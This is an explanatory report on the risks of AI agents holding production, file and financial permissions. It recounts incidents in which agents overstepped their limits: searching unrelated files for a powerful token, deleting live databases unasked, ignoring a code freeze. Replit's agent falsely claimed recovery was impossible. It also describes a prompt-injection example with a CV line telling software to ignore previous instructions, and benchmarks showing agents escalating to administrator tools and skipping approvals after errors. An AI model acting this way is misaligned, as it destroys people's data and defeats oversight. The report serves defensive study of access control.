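# AI agents with production, file and financial access: how permissions create risk, and how to audit and limit them

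## Why an agent's risk depends on what it is allowed to do

An AI agent is an AI model, usually a large language model, that pursues a task by choosing actions and carrying them out through software tools. A person states the task in ordinary language, and the model calls one tool after another until it treats the work as finished. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who wants a summary of what recent emails say about an event, saved in a text file. The agent searches the mailbox, opens messages and writes the file to disk.

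An AI model that can at worst give a wrong answer in a chat window could delete an order history or pay a false invoice once an organisation connects it to customer databases, cloud accounts, shared drives and payment services. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six government cyber security agencies from five countries say that the privileges an organisation assigns to an agent directly determine how much risk the agent can introduce. Privileges do determine how bad an agent's worst mistake can be, but the claim is slightly too strong because a careful model will make fewer mistakes than a careless one.

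### How a proposed call becomes a real effect

A language model produces only text. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) describes how that text leads to actions. The host, the program that runs the agent, gives the model a description of each tool. The model writes a structured request, such as a query to run on the orders database. The host executes the request and returns the result to the model for use in its next step.

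The host must present a credential for the database to accept the request. A credential is a password, key or token that lets its holder act on a system. The simplest credentials are fixed keys for an application programming interface (API), the set of commands that one program offers to others. Anyone who holds such a key can use it, and Surapani and colleagues point out that the receiving system cannot distinguish the intended agent from a hijacked one. Other credentials have a narrower scope, meaning the operations and resources for which they are valid, but scopes are often still coarse. OAuth, for example, is a common standard for letting one program act on a person's account at another service. An OAuth scope such as "email.send" lets the program send mail with no limit on the recipient, content or purpose.

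An agent can carry out a harmful action only if the model chooses it and the credential allows it. The model's restraint is probabilistic, whereas a properly configured scope check gives the same answer every time. Christodorescu and colleagues note that a guard that correctly refuses 99% of forbidden requests still leaves 1% for an attacker to exploit.

An agent's risk also depends on which system its credential opens. Engineers separate production, the live systems and data that customers or operations depend on, from staging, a copy of the live system used for testing. The same command can delete a test table in staging or a live one in production.

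### Least privilege, with an example

The classic rule for setting permissions is the principle of least privilege. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder argued that every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Their first reason was to limit the damage from accidents and errors. They also wanted to leave fewer programs to examine when someone suspects misuse. They argued that systems should deny access by default, because people quickly notice when a mistake in the rules blocks something a program needs, but normal use may never reveal a mistake that allows too much. This helps explain why excessive permissions last so long.

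A hypothetical example shows how the principle helps. A shop takes 100 orders an hour, keeps them in a live database and backs the database up at 2 a.m. each day. At 4 p.m. a manager asks an agent how many of last month's orders have not shipped. Some rows look like duplicates, so the agent decides to delete them before counting, but the condition in its delete command is wrong and matches every order in the table.

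Suppose the agent's credential only lets it read last night's copy of the database. The database rejects the command and returns an error. The agent then finds another way to count or gives up, and the shop has lost a few minutes.

If the same model has an administrator's token for the live database and writes the same command, the database carries it out. This deletes the order history, so warehouse staff can't see which orders to pack. Staff can restore the backup, but it is fourteen hours old, so 1,400 orders survive only in payment records and confirmation emails. If the token also covers the backups, a second wrong command can destroy those too.

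The model was equally likely to blunder both times. If *p* is the chance of this blunder and *L* is the loss that follows, the expected loss is *p* × *L*. A model that blundered a tenth as often would reduce the expected loss to a tenth. The read-only credential brings *L* close to zero for this blunder, whatever *p* is. This is called reducing the blast radius, which is everything that one wrong action or one stolen credential could damage. But using the copy means the manager's answer leaves out today's shipments, and if the copy contains customers' names and addresses, the agent can still leak them.

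### Effective authority

The read-only credential protects the shop only if the agent cannot use a stronger one. The administrator's token might sit in a configuration file that the agent can open, or the agent might work in a browser where the manager is already logged in as administrator. In either case, the agent's effective authority, meaning everything it can do in practice regardless of what the shop intended, includes deleting the live table.

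Working out effective authority is an old problem. Saltzer and Schroeder showed that to answer the question "Is there any way that O'Hara could access file X?", someone has to check whether O'Hara has access, then whether he can change the rule about who has access, then whether he can change who may change that rule, and so on.

*A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) describes two further risks from agents that reviewing permissions one at a time can miss. An agent with no access to sensitive data may have the power to approve somebody else's access, and an agent may be able to influence other agents that can do what it cannot. Permissions that are harmless separately can also create risk together. In an example from Surapani and colleagues, an assistant that combines a person's calendar, location, email and contacts can infer relationships that no single source discloses. They also warn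 that an agent's reach can grow without any change to its code when someone connects a new tool.

### What can go wrong, and how it starts

The main risks of file access are disclosure and loss. An agent that can read a confidential document and send messages can leak the document, and an agent with write access can overwrite the only copy.

The typical harms from an agent with access to APIs and production systems are outages and corruption, but the damage may not be obvious at first. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a hypothetical agent that is told to maximise a system's uptime and turns off security updates because they require reboots. The system stays up but becomes steadily easier to attack.

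Financial access puts money at risk. Saltzer and Schroeder divided security violations into the unauthorised release of information, its unauthorised modification and the denial of its use. A wrongful payment fits these categories poorly because, although it alters a record in a computer, restoring that record from a backup does not bring the money back.

A single agent can hold all of this authority. In another scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, an organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts "to reduce friction", and reviews the permissions only when it deploys the agent. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow and gains the agent's privileges, and can then alter contracts and approve payments. These actions appear in the logs as the trusted agent's, which delays detection.

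An agent can cause harm by misreading an ambiguous request or by doing more than anyone asked, as when one deleted live data belonging to the company PocketOS.

An agent can also be manipulated through prompt injection, which is text in material the agent reads that it follows as if it were an instruction from its user. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025), David C, a technical director at the United Kingdom's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of recruitment software that scores CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the software to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview, and the model does so, even though the candidate never had access to the software.

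Finally, someone can steal the agent's credentials. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners blame keys and tokens that organisations never change, share among several agents or protect poorly. The thief can then send commands directly, without going through the agent.

A better model should make fewer errors and may resist more prompt injections, but it does nothing to stop a thief who already has the token. Narrow permissions limit the damage in all three cases, which is a good reason to start with them.

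### The confused deputy

A well-known precedent for the link between permissions and manipulation comes from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) calls it "a nearly true story".

Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, in a directory called SYSX. A user who ran the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also recorded statistics about its own use in a file in SYSX, so Tymshare's staff gave it permission to write to files in that directory, which also held the company's billing file. One user learned the billing file's name and gave it to the compiler as the destination for the debugging output. The user didn't have permission to write there, but the compiler did, so the operating system let it write over the billing file.

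Hardy finds a problem with each obvious fix. The compiler could refuse to write any output file in SYSX, but some users might legitimately need to write there. It could refuse the billing file by name, but SYSX held other sensitive files, and the list would need updating whenever someone added another. The underlying problem was that the compiler "serves two masters". It had authority from the user to write the debugging output and from Tymshare to write the statistics, but it could not state which authority it was using. Tymshare then gave programs a way to "switch hats" between two authorities, but soon had applications that needed more than two.

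Hardy's solution was the capability, a token that identifies a file and grants permission to write to it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file. The user would have no capability for the billing file, so could not direct the compiler to write there.

An agent that uses its owner's permissions while reading text from strangers is in the same position as the compiler. Surapani and colleagues describe one such case. A user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox, and one message contains a request to make a payment. The agent passes this request to a second agent that handles finance, but the restriction to reading is lost in the handoff. The payment service receives a valid credential and makes the payment. The service can identify the caller, but it has no way to detect that a stranger's email prompted the call.

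The compiler was easier to secure than an agent in one respect. Separate parts of it wrote the statistics and the debugging output, so a programmer could in principle tell each part which authority to use. David C argues that this can't be done with a language model, because it takes in instructions and data as a single stream of text and predicts what comes next. He calls it an "inherently confusable deputy" and doubts that prompt injection will ever be completely fixed. He says designers should assume that a successful injection is as bad as giving the attacker the agent's tools. He also repeats a rule from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model processing text from some party should have its privileges reduced to that party's. Under this rule, an agent that reads mail from the general public would have only the tools its owner would give to the general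 public.

Following that rule makes an agent less useful. Christodorescu and colleagues observe that agents are useful partly because they pick up instructions while working, from a tool's documentation or from a page that points to another page. An agent that ignored everything it read could not do much. Limiting what the agent can do after reading seems more promising than hoping it always ignores the right instructions.

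### Why agents end up with broad access

For an ordinary program, least privilege is at least a well-defined goal. The developer of a phone app knows what the app does and can ask for matching permissions, and a reviewer can check the request against the code. An agent has no fixed purpose. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to "comment on GitLab issue 745 that we're done" in GitLab, a service where programmers store code and track problems. The agent needs to open that issue and write in its comment box, but it needs no other access to GitLab or to the user's browser session. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the agent no longer needs write access. Nobody could have specified either set of permissions before hearing the request.

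Developers tend to grant an agent, at the start, every permission it might need. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) explains that permissions broad enough for all the tasks an agent supports will often exceed what any one task requires, and that an attacker can use the excess through an injected instruction. For example, if an agent has 20 kinds of task and each needs three permissions that no other task needs, the agent holds 60 permissions, and 57 of them are unused during any one task. Agents also don't reliably limit themselves to the access they need. In tests that the same paper cites, six of eleven agents chose needlessly powerful tools in more than 30% of cases.

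Much of the current literature recommends matching an agent's permissions to its task. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers scope permissions to the current task rather than to an agent's lasting identity, and that any wider access require explicit authorisation. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) suggests that this is easier for agents than for people. Companies settled for permissions by job role because they could not reissue an employee's access for every new piece of work. An agent's task arrives as text that software can read, so software can work out the permissions when it assigns the task and issue only the credentials the task needs. Nobody can then misuse the credentials it withholds, however capable the agent becomes.

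The last point is sound, provided that the agent has no other route to the same power. The claim that permissions can be inferred from the task is less certain. "Triage these tickets", an example from Surapani and colleagues, states a goal without specifying the operations, and they warn that a manipulated prompt may contain requests for more than the task needs. Follow-up requests are also difficult because the agent may already have read untrusted text. Christodorescu and colleagues note that clearing its context before setting new permissions is secure but discards useful work. Software can probably set permissions most safely from the user's own words, before the agent has read anything from outside. There is no settled method yet for tasks whose needs emerge only partway through. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say more bluntly that organisations should never give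 agents broad or unrestricted access, and should use them only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks.

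## How agents with production access have destroyed live data

PocketOS, mentioned earlier, makes software that car rental firms use to manage bookings, payments and customer records. It lost its live database on Friday 24 April 2026. The case is unusually well documented because the company's founder, Jer Crane, and its hosting provider, Railway, both published accounts. They disagree about several things, but both identify the same command as the one that deleted the data.

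### PocketOS, step by step

The agent ran Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in Cursor, a program for writing code with AI models. According to Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the agent was doing a routine task in staging when it hit a credential mismatch, which roughly means that the system expected a different password or key. The agent tried to fix this by deleting a volume, a virtual disk that Railway keeps for a customer, though nobody had asked it to delete anything.

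The agent needed a credential to delete the volume, so it searched for one and found a token in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web addresses for its services. Crane says the company did not know that the token also allowed every other operation in Railway's API, including deleting volumes.

The agent then sent a single request containing the token, the volume's ID and the name of the delete operation. Railway's API accepted the token and deleted the volume, which held the production database, without requiring confirmation. Crane says the deletion took nine seconds.

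The backups were deleted too, because Railway kept a volume's backups on the volume itself. Crane quotes Railway's documentation: "wiping a volume deletes all backups". The newest copy that PocketOS could still use was three months old.

PocketOS had given the agent a staging task, but the agent could also delete production data because a file it could open contained a token that allowed this. Someone who reviewed only the permissions PocketOS had deliberately granted would have missed that risk.

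Neither Crane nor Railway explains how an agent working in staging came to target a production volume. The agent later wrote that it had assumed the volume belonged only to staging and hadn't checked whether the two environments shared it. That may be true, but an agent's account of its own reasons is weak evidence.

On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect their cars and the rental firms had no record of who they were. Crane restored the three-month-old backup and spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. Firms that had signed up within the last three months had no accounts in the restored database, although the payment company Stripe was still billing them.

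### What Crane and Railway disagree about

Crane writes that every Railway token is "effectively root", meaning that its holder can do anything. Mahmoud Abdelwahab, who works in developer relations at Railway, replied in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. He says that Railway also offered tokens limited to one workspace or one project, and that customers could narrow a project token to a single environment. PocketOS's token covered its whole account. Abdelwahab concedes that Railway didn't make the choice obvious, and that the easiest way to create a token gave it more access than the work required.

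The narrower tokens might not have protected PocketOS's data. They limit where the holder can act, but Abdelwahab doesn't say they limit what the holder can do there. A token for managing a live service's web addresses would presumably need access to production, so it might still have been able to delete the production volume. Abdelwahab mentions finer permissions only for OAuth, which Railway intends for outside applications. So Crane seems to be wrong that Railway had no narrower tokens, but he may be right that it had none suitable for this job.

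They also describe the missing safeguard differently. Crane complains that nothing prevented a valid request from causing total loss. Abdelwahab says Railway did have a safeguard, since anyone who deleted a volume through its dashboard had 48 hours to undo it. The agent used an older route into the API that had no such delay (Railway has since added one). Both descriptions fit the facts, and a safeguard that exists only in the dashboard doesn't protect against an agent that sends commands directly to the API.

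### The date, and how much data came back

The incident happened on Friday 24 April. Crane says that it happened on a Friday afternoon and calls 23 April the day before, and the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page also gives 24 April. Some reports misdate it. ChatAI's *AI Coding Agent Deletes Startup's Entire Production Database in 9 Seconds* (2026) gives "Friday, April 25", but 25 April was a Saturday.

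It is less clear how much data was recovered. Crane published his post on Saturday, before Railway had recovered anything. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reports that Crane announced the recovery on Sunday and said Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, had got the data restored within 30 minutes of finding out. Those 30 minutes began when the two men made contact, about two days after the deletion. Abdelwahab says that the customer has "all their data" back and that Railway keeps separate off-site backups in case of disaster.

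PocketOS most likely got back all or nearly all of its data, although two outlets report otherwise. The Deep Dive's *An AI Coding Agent Deleted a Startup’s Entire Database in 9 Seconds* reports that a three-month gap remains after Railway's restoration, and Techzine reports that PocketOS could not fully recover the data of the past few months. But The Deep Dive describes the gap as running from PocketOS's last external backup to the deletion. Crane had that same gap on Saturday, when he had only the old backup, and it would be strange for it to remain after Railway restored a different, newer copy. Most likely, both outlets reported the earlier loss as if it were current. Still, the claim that all the data was recovered comes from Railway, and neither company gives the age of the copy that Railway restored.

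### Replit and SaaStr

Nine months earlier, an agent made by Replit deleted a live database belonging to SaaStr, a community for people who run software businesses. Replit's platform builds software from plain-language requests. SaaStr's founder, Jason Lemkin, had spent nine days building an application with the agent, and he posted about the deletion on 18 July 2025. SaaStr says the database held records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies.

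Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change anything. Software can enforce a freeze on a team of engineers by rejecting their changes, but Lemkin's freeze existed only as an instruction to the agent. SaaStr says it gave the agent eleven warnings in capital letters, and that Replit's platform had no way to enforce a freeze. The agent could therefore still run any command it could have run before.

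Replit's agent could reach SaaStr's live data all along because the application had only one database, which held the real records and which the agent also used for testing. SaaStr had assumed that Replit kept a separate database for development. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. Fortune (2025) reports that Replit responded by automatically separating development databases from production ones and starting work on a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything.

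The agent then told Lemkin that he could not roll the database back. He tried anyway, and the rollback worked. The Stack pointed out that Replit's introductory guide already described a rollback feature that covered database changes. SaaStr says the agent's false statement nearly prevented the recovery.

### DataTalks.Club

In *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, the engineer Alexey Grigorev, writing as alexeyondata, describes how on the night of 26 February 2026 Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, destroyed a platform he ran. Students of DataTalks.Club, an online teaching community, used the platform to submit their coursework.

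Grigorev was moving a different website to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. He used Terraform, a program that creates and removes cloud resources to match a written description. Terraform relies on a state file, its record of what it has already created. The agent advised him to keep the new website separate from the course platform, but he combined them to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

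Grigorev had recently changed computers and left the state file on the old one. Without it, Terraform treated the existing systems as missing and began to create them again. He noticed the long list of new resources, stopped the process and told the agent to find and delete only the duplicates. Meanwhile, he copied his Terraform files, including the state file, from the old computer and pointed the agent to them.

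The agent unpacked these files and, without Grigorev noticing, replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the real course platform. The agent then said it would use Terraform's "destroy" command because this would be cleaner than deleting the duplicates one at a time. That seemed logical to Grigorev, so he let it go ahead. Terraform deleted everything listed in the old file, including the network, the servers and the database, which held two and a half years of coursework. The automatic backups disappeared too.

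To get a faster reply from AWS, Grigorev upgraded to a support plan that added about 10% to his bill. AWS's support staff found a backup that he could not see from his own account and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. One table alone held 1,943,200 rows.

Fortune (2026) traced the loss to a small setup mistake on a new laptop. That mistake explains the duplicates, but the live database was safe until the agent loaded the old state file and ran the destroy command. Grigorev blamed himself for letting an agent run commands he should have checked and for relying on backups he had never fully tested.

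### Amazon's Kiro

The facts are most contested in a case at AWS. The Financial Times' *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December* cites four people familiar with the matter. They said that AWS engineers let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, change a live system in mid-December 2025, and that the agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment". This interrupted the system for 13 hours. Employees said AWS gave its AI tools the same permissions as the engineer using them, and that the engineers had not needed a second person's approval, though they normally would.

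Amazon said in a published rebuttal that the interruption affected only Cost Explorer, a service that shows customers what they are spending, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customer had contacted it about the problem. It blamed a "misconfigured role", meaning permissions that someone had set up wrongly, and said the same thing could happen with any tool or a manual change. But it did not deny that Kiro was involved or that the agent deleted the environment. It also said it had since made peer review mandatory for production access.

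Amazon had told the Financial Times that Kiro asks for authorisation by default before it acts, and that the engineer had broader permissions than expected. Authorisation requests and permissions are separate controls. Either somebody approved the deletion when Kiro asked, or somebody had turned the default off, and Amazon doesn't say which. A senior AWS employee told the newspaper that the engineers had let the agent work "without intervention".

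The newspaper also reported a second outage involving an AI tool. Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false", but a spokesperson later told GeekWire that the event had happened in another part of Amazon.

Neither side reports that Kiro destroyed any data, so this case is an outage and the other three are losses of data.

| Case | Task given | Credential used | Missing barrier | Loss | Recovery |
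|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS, April 2026 | Routine work in staging | Account-wide token from an unrelated file | Narrow token, delay before deletion, recent backup elsewhere | Production database and its backups | Railway restored the data after about two days, apparently in full |
| SaaStr (Replit), July 2025 | Build an application, then change nothing during a freeze | The agent's standing access to the only database | Separate development database, enforced freeze | Records of about 1,200 executives and 1,200 companies | Lemkin rolled the database back himself |
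| DataTalks.Club, February 2026 | Delete duplicate cloud resources | Grigorev's own access to AWS | Human check of the deletion list, separate setups, independent backups | Database, network and servers | AWS restored a hidden backup after 24 hours |
| AWS (Kiro), December 2025 | Resolve a problem in a live system | An engineer's permissions, broader than expected according to Amazon | Second person's approval | 13 hours of Cost Explorer in one region | Service resumed, with no reported loss of data |

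### Did the agent or the access rules cause the loss?

Some people blame the agent for guessing when it should have checked or asked, while others blame access rules that would have let a careless employee do the same damage. Amazon took the second view in its rebuttal, as did Darren Guccione, chief executive of Keeper Security, who told ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took for an AI agent to wipe* that PocketOS had suffered "an access control failure enabled by unconstrained autonomy". Cooper combined the two views, telling Leib that a "rogue customer AI" had held a token with full permissions.

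Each party has a reason to prefer its own account. Keeper sells tools for controlling access. Amazon sells Kiro, and reports that it deletes things could put off customers. Crane blames both Cursor and Railway, but PocketOS had left a powerful token in a file and had not updated its external backup for three months.

It seems that a careless employee could have done the same damage in all four cases. Abdelwahab says that Railway's API treated the agent's request as it would have treated one from a person or a script. Anyone testing SaaStr's application could have wiped its only database. A person who ran Terraform's destroy command with the wrong state file would have done the same damage to the course platform. Amazon says that the engineer at AWS had broader permissions than expected and that a manual change could have caused the same problem.

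But an employee asked to fix a login problem in staging would be unlikely to search unrelated files for a token and then use it to delete a disk. If one did, their employer would not call it merely an access control failure. Most people would also have respected the freeze by the second or third warning in capitals. Amazon argued that any tool could have caused the outage, but that doesn't show how likely each tool was to cause it. The company told the Financial Times that it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but it gave no error rate for the tools or for people.

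Blaming the agent is reasonable in the PocketOS case, where it took a destructive step that nobody had requested. It is less so in the DataTalks.Club case, because the agent gave good advice about keeping the two systems apart, which Grigorev rejected, and announced the destroy command before running it. The agent made a serious mistake with the state file, but Grigorev had a chance to catch it and didn't, because the agent's reasoning sounded sensible.

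Crane stresses that PocketOS was using what he calls the best model the industry sells, with explicit safety rules in the project's configuration. The failure shows that neither a strong model nor a written rule guarantees that an agent will act safely, though one case can't show that better models fail as often as worse ones. The eleven warnings at SaaStr are further evidence that written rules are not a guarantee.

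The two explanations mostly concern different parts of the risk. The agent's behaviour strongly affects *p*, the chance of a blunder, while access rules and backups largely determine *L*, the loss that follows. If PocketOS's token had been unable to delete volumes, the agent's guess would have produced an error message. Amazon's point about permissions is therefore reasonable, but "not AI" is an overstatement if the agent chose to delete the environment, as the newspaper's sources say. People deciding what access to grant have more reason to focus on the access rules, because they can change those today and can't do much about the model.

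### Why an agent's "confession" is weak evidence

Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, and it replied with what he calls a written confession. It wrote that it had guessed instead of verifying, had not read Railway's documentation and had violated every principle it was given. Replit's agent also wrote a confession of sorts, which said that it had panicked when its queries returned no results. Many news reports repeated these statements as if they were testimony.

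A language model writes by predicting what text is likely to come next. When Crane asked his question, the model's input would normally have included its safety rules, a record of the commands it had run and his request for an explanation. An apology that lists broken rules is a very likely continuation of that text, whether or not it describes the computation that led to the deletion. The model can reread the commands it ran, but it has no record of why it ran them, so it has to make up a plausible explanation.

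Parts of such an account may still be accurate. The command Railway published shows that the agent deleted the volume, and Crane can confirm that he never asked for that. But nobody can check in the same way whether the agent "guessed" that the deletion would stay within staging. It might have produced the command without representing the deletion's scope.

In its PocketOS confession, the agent also said it had broken a rule that, read literally, didn't cover what it did. The rule, which the confession quotes more fully than any other, forbids destructive git commands unless the user requests them. Git is a program that tracks versions of code, and deleting a Railway volume is not a git command. A person reading the confession to find out which safeguard failed could mistake this rule for one against deleting volumes.

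Replit's agent gives a stronger reason for doubt, because it said that recovery was impossible, and Lemkin could test that claim. It was false. Lemkin told Fortune that next time he would challenge such a statement. SaaStr calls the claim a lie and an attempt at concealment, but a model can make a false statement about a database without intending to hide anything, and the published facts don't show which happened here.

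The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database"* sensibly advised readers to treat the self-reported details with some skepticism. Guccione, by contrast, called the agent's explanation "revealing" and used it to support his diagnosis. His diagnosis holds without that explanation, because the token's permissions and the location of the backups are facts about Railway's systems.

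Records made at the time are better evidence. A log can show which files the agent opened, when it found the token and what it sent to the API. To learn why it acted, an investigator could recreate the situation in a test environment and run the agent many times, changing one detail at a time. If the agent stopped deleting volumes when the login problem was removed, that would be better evidence of why it acted than an apology.

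### What case counts can show

These cases show that agents can destroy live data while doing ordinary work, with no attacker involved. In each one, the agent had much more access than its task needed, and nothing outside the model stopped the harmful command. At PocketOS and DataTalks.Club, the backups that the customer could see were lost along with the data, and the customer recovered only because the hosting company had another copy. Anyone with a similar setup can check for the same weaknesses without knowing how common they are.

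We can't tell from these cases how often agents destroy live data. Crane lists several earlier complaints about Cursor, including one from a user who typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING" and then watched the agent run more commands. The complaints make it believable that such failures could happen again, but Crane compiled them while arguing that Cursor was to blame, and the list leaves out sessions in which nothing went wrong.

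Publicity also distorts the record. Leib reports that Crane's post had more than 6.8 million views within days. The AWS outage became public only because employees talked to a newspaper. A company that restores its data from a backup has little reason to tell anyone, so the public cases probably miss many small accidents and favour dramatic ones. They may also favour cases in which the data was recovered, since founders find those easier to talk about. Three recoveries out of three are therefore weak evidence that deleted data can usually be recovered.

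Incident databases have these problems too, along with some of their own. The AI Incident Database and the OECD's database both include the PocketOS case, so adding their totals would count it twice. Software wrote the OECD's entry, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, which lists "significant data loss" but doesn't mention the recovery.

Even a much larger count would not give a failure rate. If a company reviewed 100,000 software incidents and found that agents caused ten of them, the agents' share of incidents would be one in 10,000. That share would rise if ordinary software failures became rarer, even if agents behaved as before. It would also be small if few companies had yet given agents access to production.

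To calculate a failure rate per deployment, we need to know how many deployed agents had the power to delete live data. Suppose ten agents do so in a year. The rate is one in 100 if 1,000 agents had that power, but one in 100,000 if a million did. A list of the ten cases can't show which rate is correct.

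## How often agents use more authority than a task needs

An operator who gives an agent both a narrow tool and a powerful one is trusting it to use the powerful one only when necessary. The agent that deleted PocketOS's data looked for a stronger credential after an ordinary login problem. One case can't show how common this is, but researchers have since measured it in simulations. Most of the models they tested often used more authority than they needed, and a model that was very careful in one test was not careful in another, so operators shouldn't rely on an agent's restraint.

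### How ToolPrivBench works

As mentioned earlier, *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) found that six of eleven agents chose needlessly powerful tools in more than 30% of cases. Its benchmark, ToolPrivBench, has 544 simulated scenarios in areas such as databases, healthcare and cloud infrastructure. Each scenario gives the agent a task and six tools, any of which can finish the task alone. Three weaker tools work through normal channels, and three stronger tools have wider access, make bigger changes or bypass checks.

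In one scenario, the agent must record that an employee has a new manager. The weaker tools make the change through the normal HR system, which validates and logs it. One stronger tool writes directly to the employee database, and another uses master credentials to update every company directory.

The agent has five turns. The first call to each weaker tool returns a temporary error, such as a message that the service is down for maintenance, but a second call to the same tool works. The stronger tools always work immediately. The errors never concern permissions, so the agent has no reason to think it needs more authority.

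The benchmark's rate of over-privileged use is the share of scenarios in which the agent calls a stronger tool within five turns, before trying every weaker one. The rate is meaningful only if the weaker tools are sufficient for the task, so Yang and colleagues had two AI models judge every tool and two people check the scenarios that passed.

Alibaba's Qwen3-8B had the highest rate, 64.9%, followed by Meta's Llama-3.1-8B at 55.9%. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Z.ai's GLM-5 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 were below 10%. Most models were especially prone to using administrator powers or skipping validation and approval. The much larger Qwen3.5-397B used administrator powers in 42.4% of the relevant scenarios and skipped validation and approval in 45.7%, but chose tools that affected more users or systems than necessary in only 13.1%. Skipping approval is a particular risk for operators who rely on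 it to catch an agent's mistakes.

### Failure as a trigger

GPT-5.2 used a stronger tool too early in 53 of the 544 scenarios, or 9.7%. In 5 of those cases, it chose the stronger tool first. The other 48 came after at least one error, 13 of them after it had tried one weaker tool and 35 after it had tried two.

The rate rises faster than those counts, because fewer runs remained at each step. GPT-5.2 chose a stronger tool first in 0.9% of runs. That left at most 539 runs, so the 13 cases after one weaker tool are at least 2.4%. At most 526 runs then remained, so the 35 later cases are at least 6.7%.

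Yang and colleagues describe a run in which the small model Qwen3-4B had to enrol a student in a biology course. The normal enrolment tool returned an error with an instruction to retry the request. Instead, the model called an administrator's tool that forced the enrolment and bypassed all the usual constraints.

These results don't prove that the errors caused the escalation, because the weaker tools always failed at first. In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (October 2026), Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues reran all 544 scenarios on eight models. On three small models, they also ran a version in which every tool worked the first time. Qwen3-8B's rate was 56.6% with the errors and 8.1% without them, and Qwen3-30B-A3B's was 63.4% with them and 6.1% without. Llama-3.1-8B's rate was 12.9% in both versions, but after an error it often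 called tools that didn't exist.

Parkinson and colleagues didn't run the error-free version on GPT-5.2, but the model's first choices are a reasonable substitute because it made them before anything had gone wrong. Those choices suggest a rate of about 1%. An agent that looks restrained in a demonstration where everything works may therefore behave quite differently during an outage.

### What the rate does and doesn't measure

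ToolPrivBench's rates don't predict what agents will do in production. Its tools are simulated, and real tools don't fail on every first call. If the weaker tools had failed in only 2% of runs, and those runs had gone as they did in the rerun, Qwen3-8B's rate would have been about 9%. The benchmark also guarantees that the weaker tools can do the task, whereas a real task sometimes needs the stronger tool.

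The rates also depend on the test's set-up. Llama-3.1-8B fell from 55.9% in the original study to 12.9% in the rerun, and DeepSeek-v3.2 fell from 31.8% to 18.6%. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed by only a few percentage points. Developers have since released newer models.

These limits mostly make the rates look too high, but the definition also lowers them by excluding some unnecessary uses of stronger tools. It doesn't count cases where the agent calls a stronger tool after each weaker one has failed once, even if a retry would have worked. Parkinson and colleagues also counted those cases. GPT-5.2 used a stronger tool too early in 5.7% of scenarios and at some point in 16.0%. For Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, the figures were 18.0% and 87.3%.

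An agent can't know that a retry will work, but it can stop and tell the user what happened, as Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually did. It tried each weaker tool once, reported the errors and often said it had deliberately avoided the stronger tools. It therefore completed only 19.9% of the scenarios. Most operators would probably prefer an unfinished task to an unrequested administrator override, though a retry would have been better than either.

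### FORTIS and other tests

*FORTIS* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten mostly newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on their choice of skills and tools. Skills are written instructions for how an agent should do a kind of task, what it may do and which tools to use. In one test, the model chose a skill from a list of 20 for each of 600 requests about email, online shopping or files. In another, it received a skill's full text and chose tools for each of 1,543 requests. The models only stated their choices, so nothing failed partway through, but the broader options were often more convenient. For example, a narrow tool for counting messages needs the name of a folder and an account, while a broad inbox summary needs neither.

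The models failed on 35.5% to 52.7% of requests when choosing skills and 45.2% to 66.6% when choosing tools. They chose the wrong skill only 3.3% to 16.7% of the time when the wording of the request made the necessary authority clear, but failed 75.3% to 87.3% of the time when it suggested a wider scope than the task needed.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 was tested on both benchmarks. Its rate on ToolPrivBench was 2.6% in the original study, but in *FORTIS* it failed on 40.3% of the skill choices and 56.8% of the tool choices, almost always by choosing an option with more authority than the task needed. One possible reason is that ToolPrivBench's stronger tools often have "admin" or "force" in their names, which makes the danger easy to notice, while the broad options in *FORTIS* are presented as convenient.

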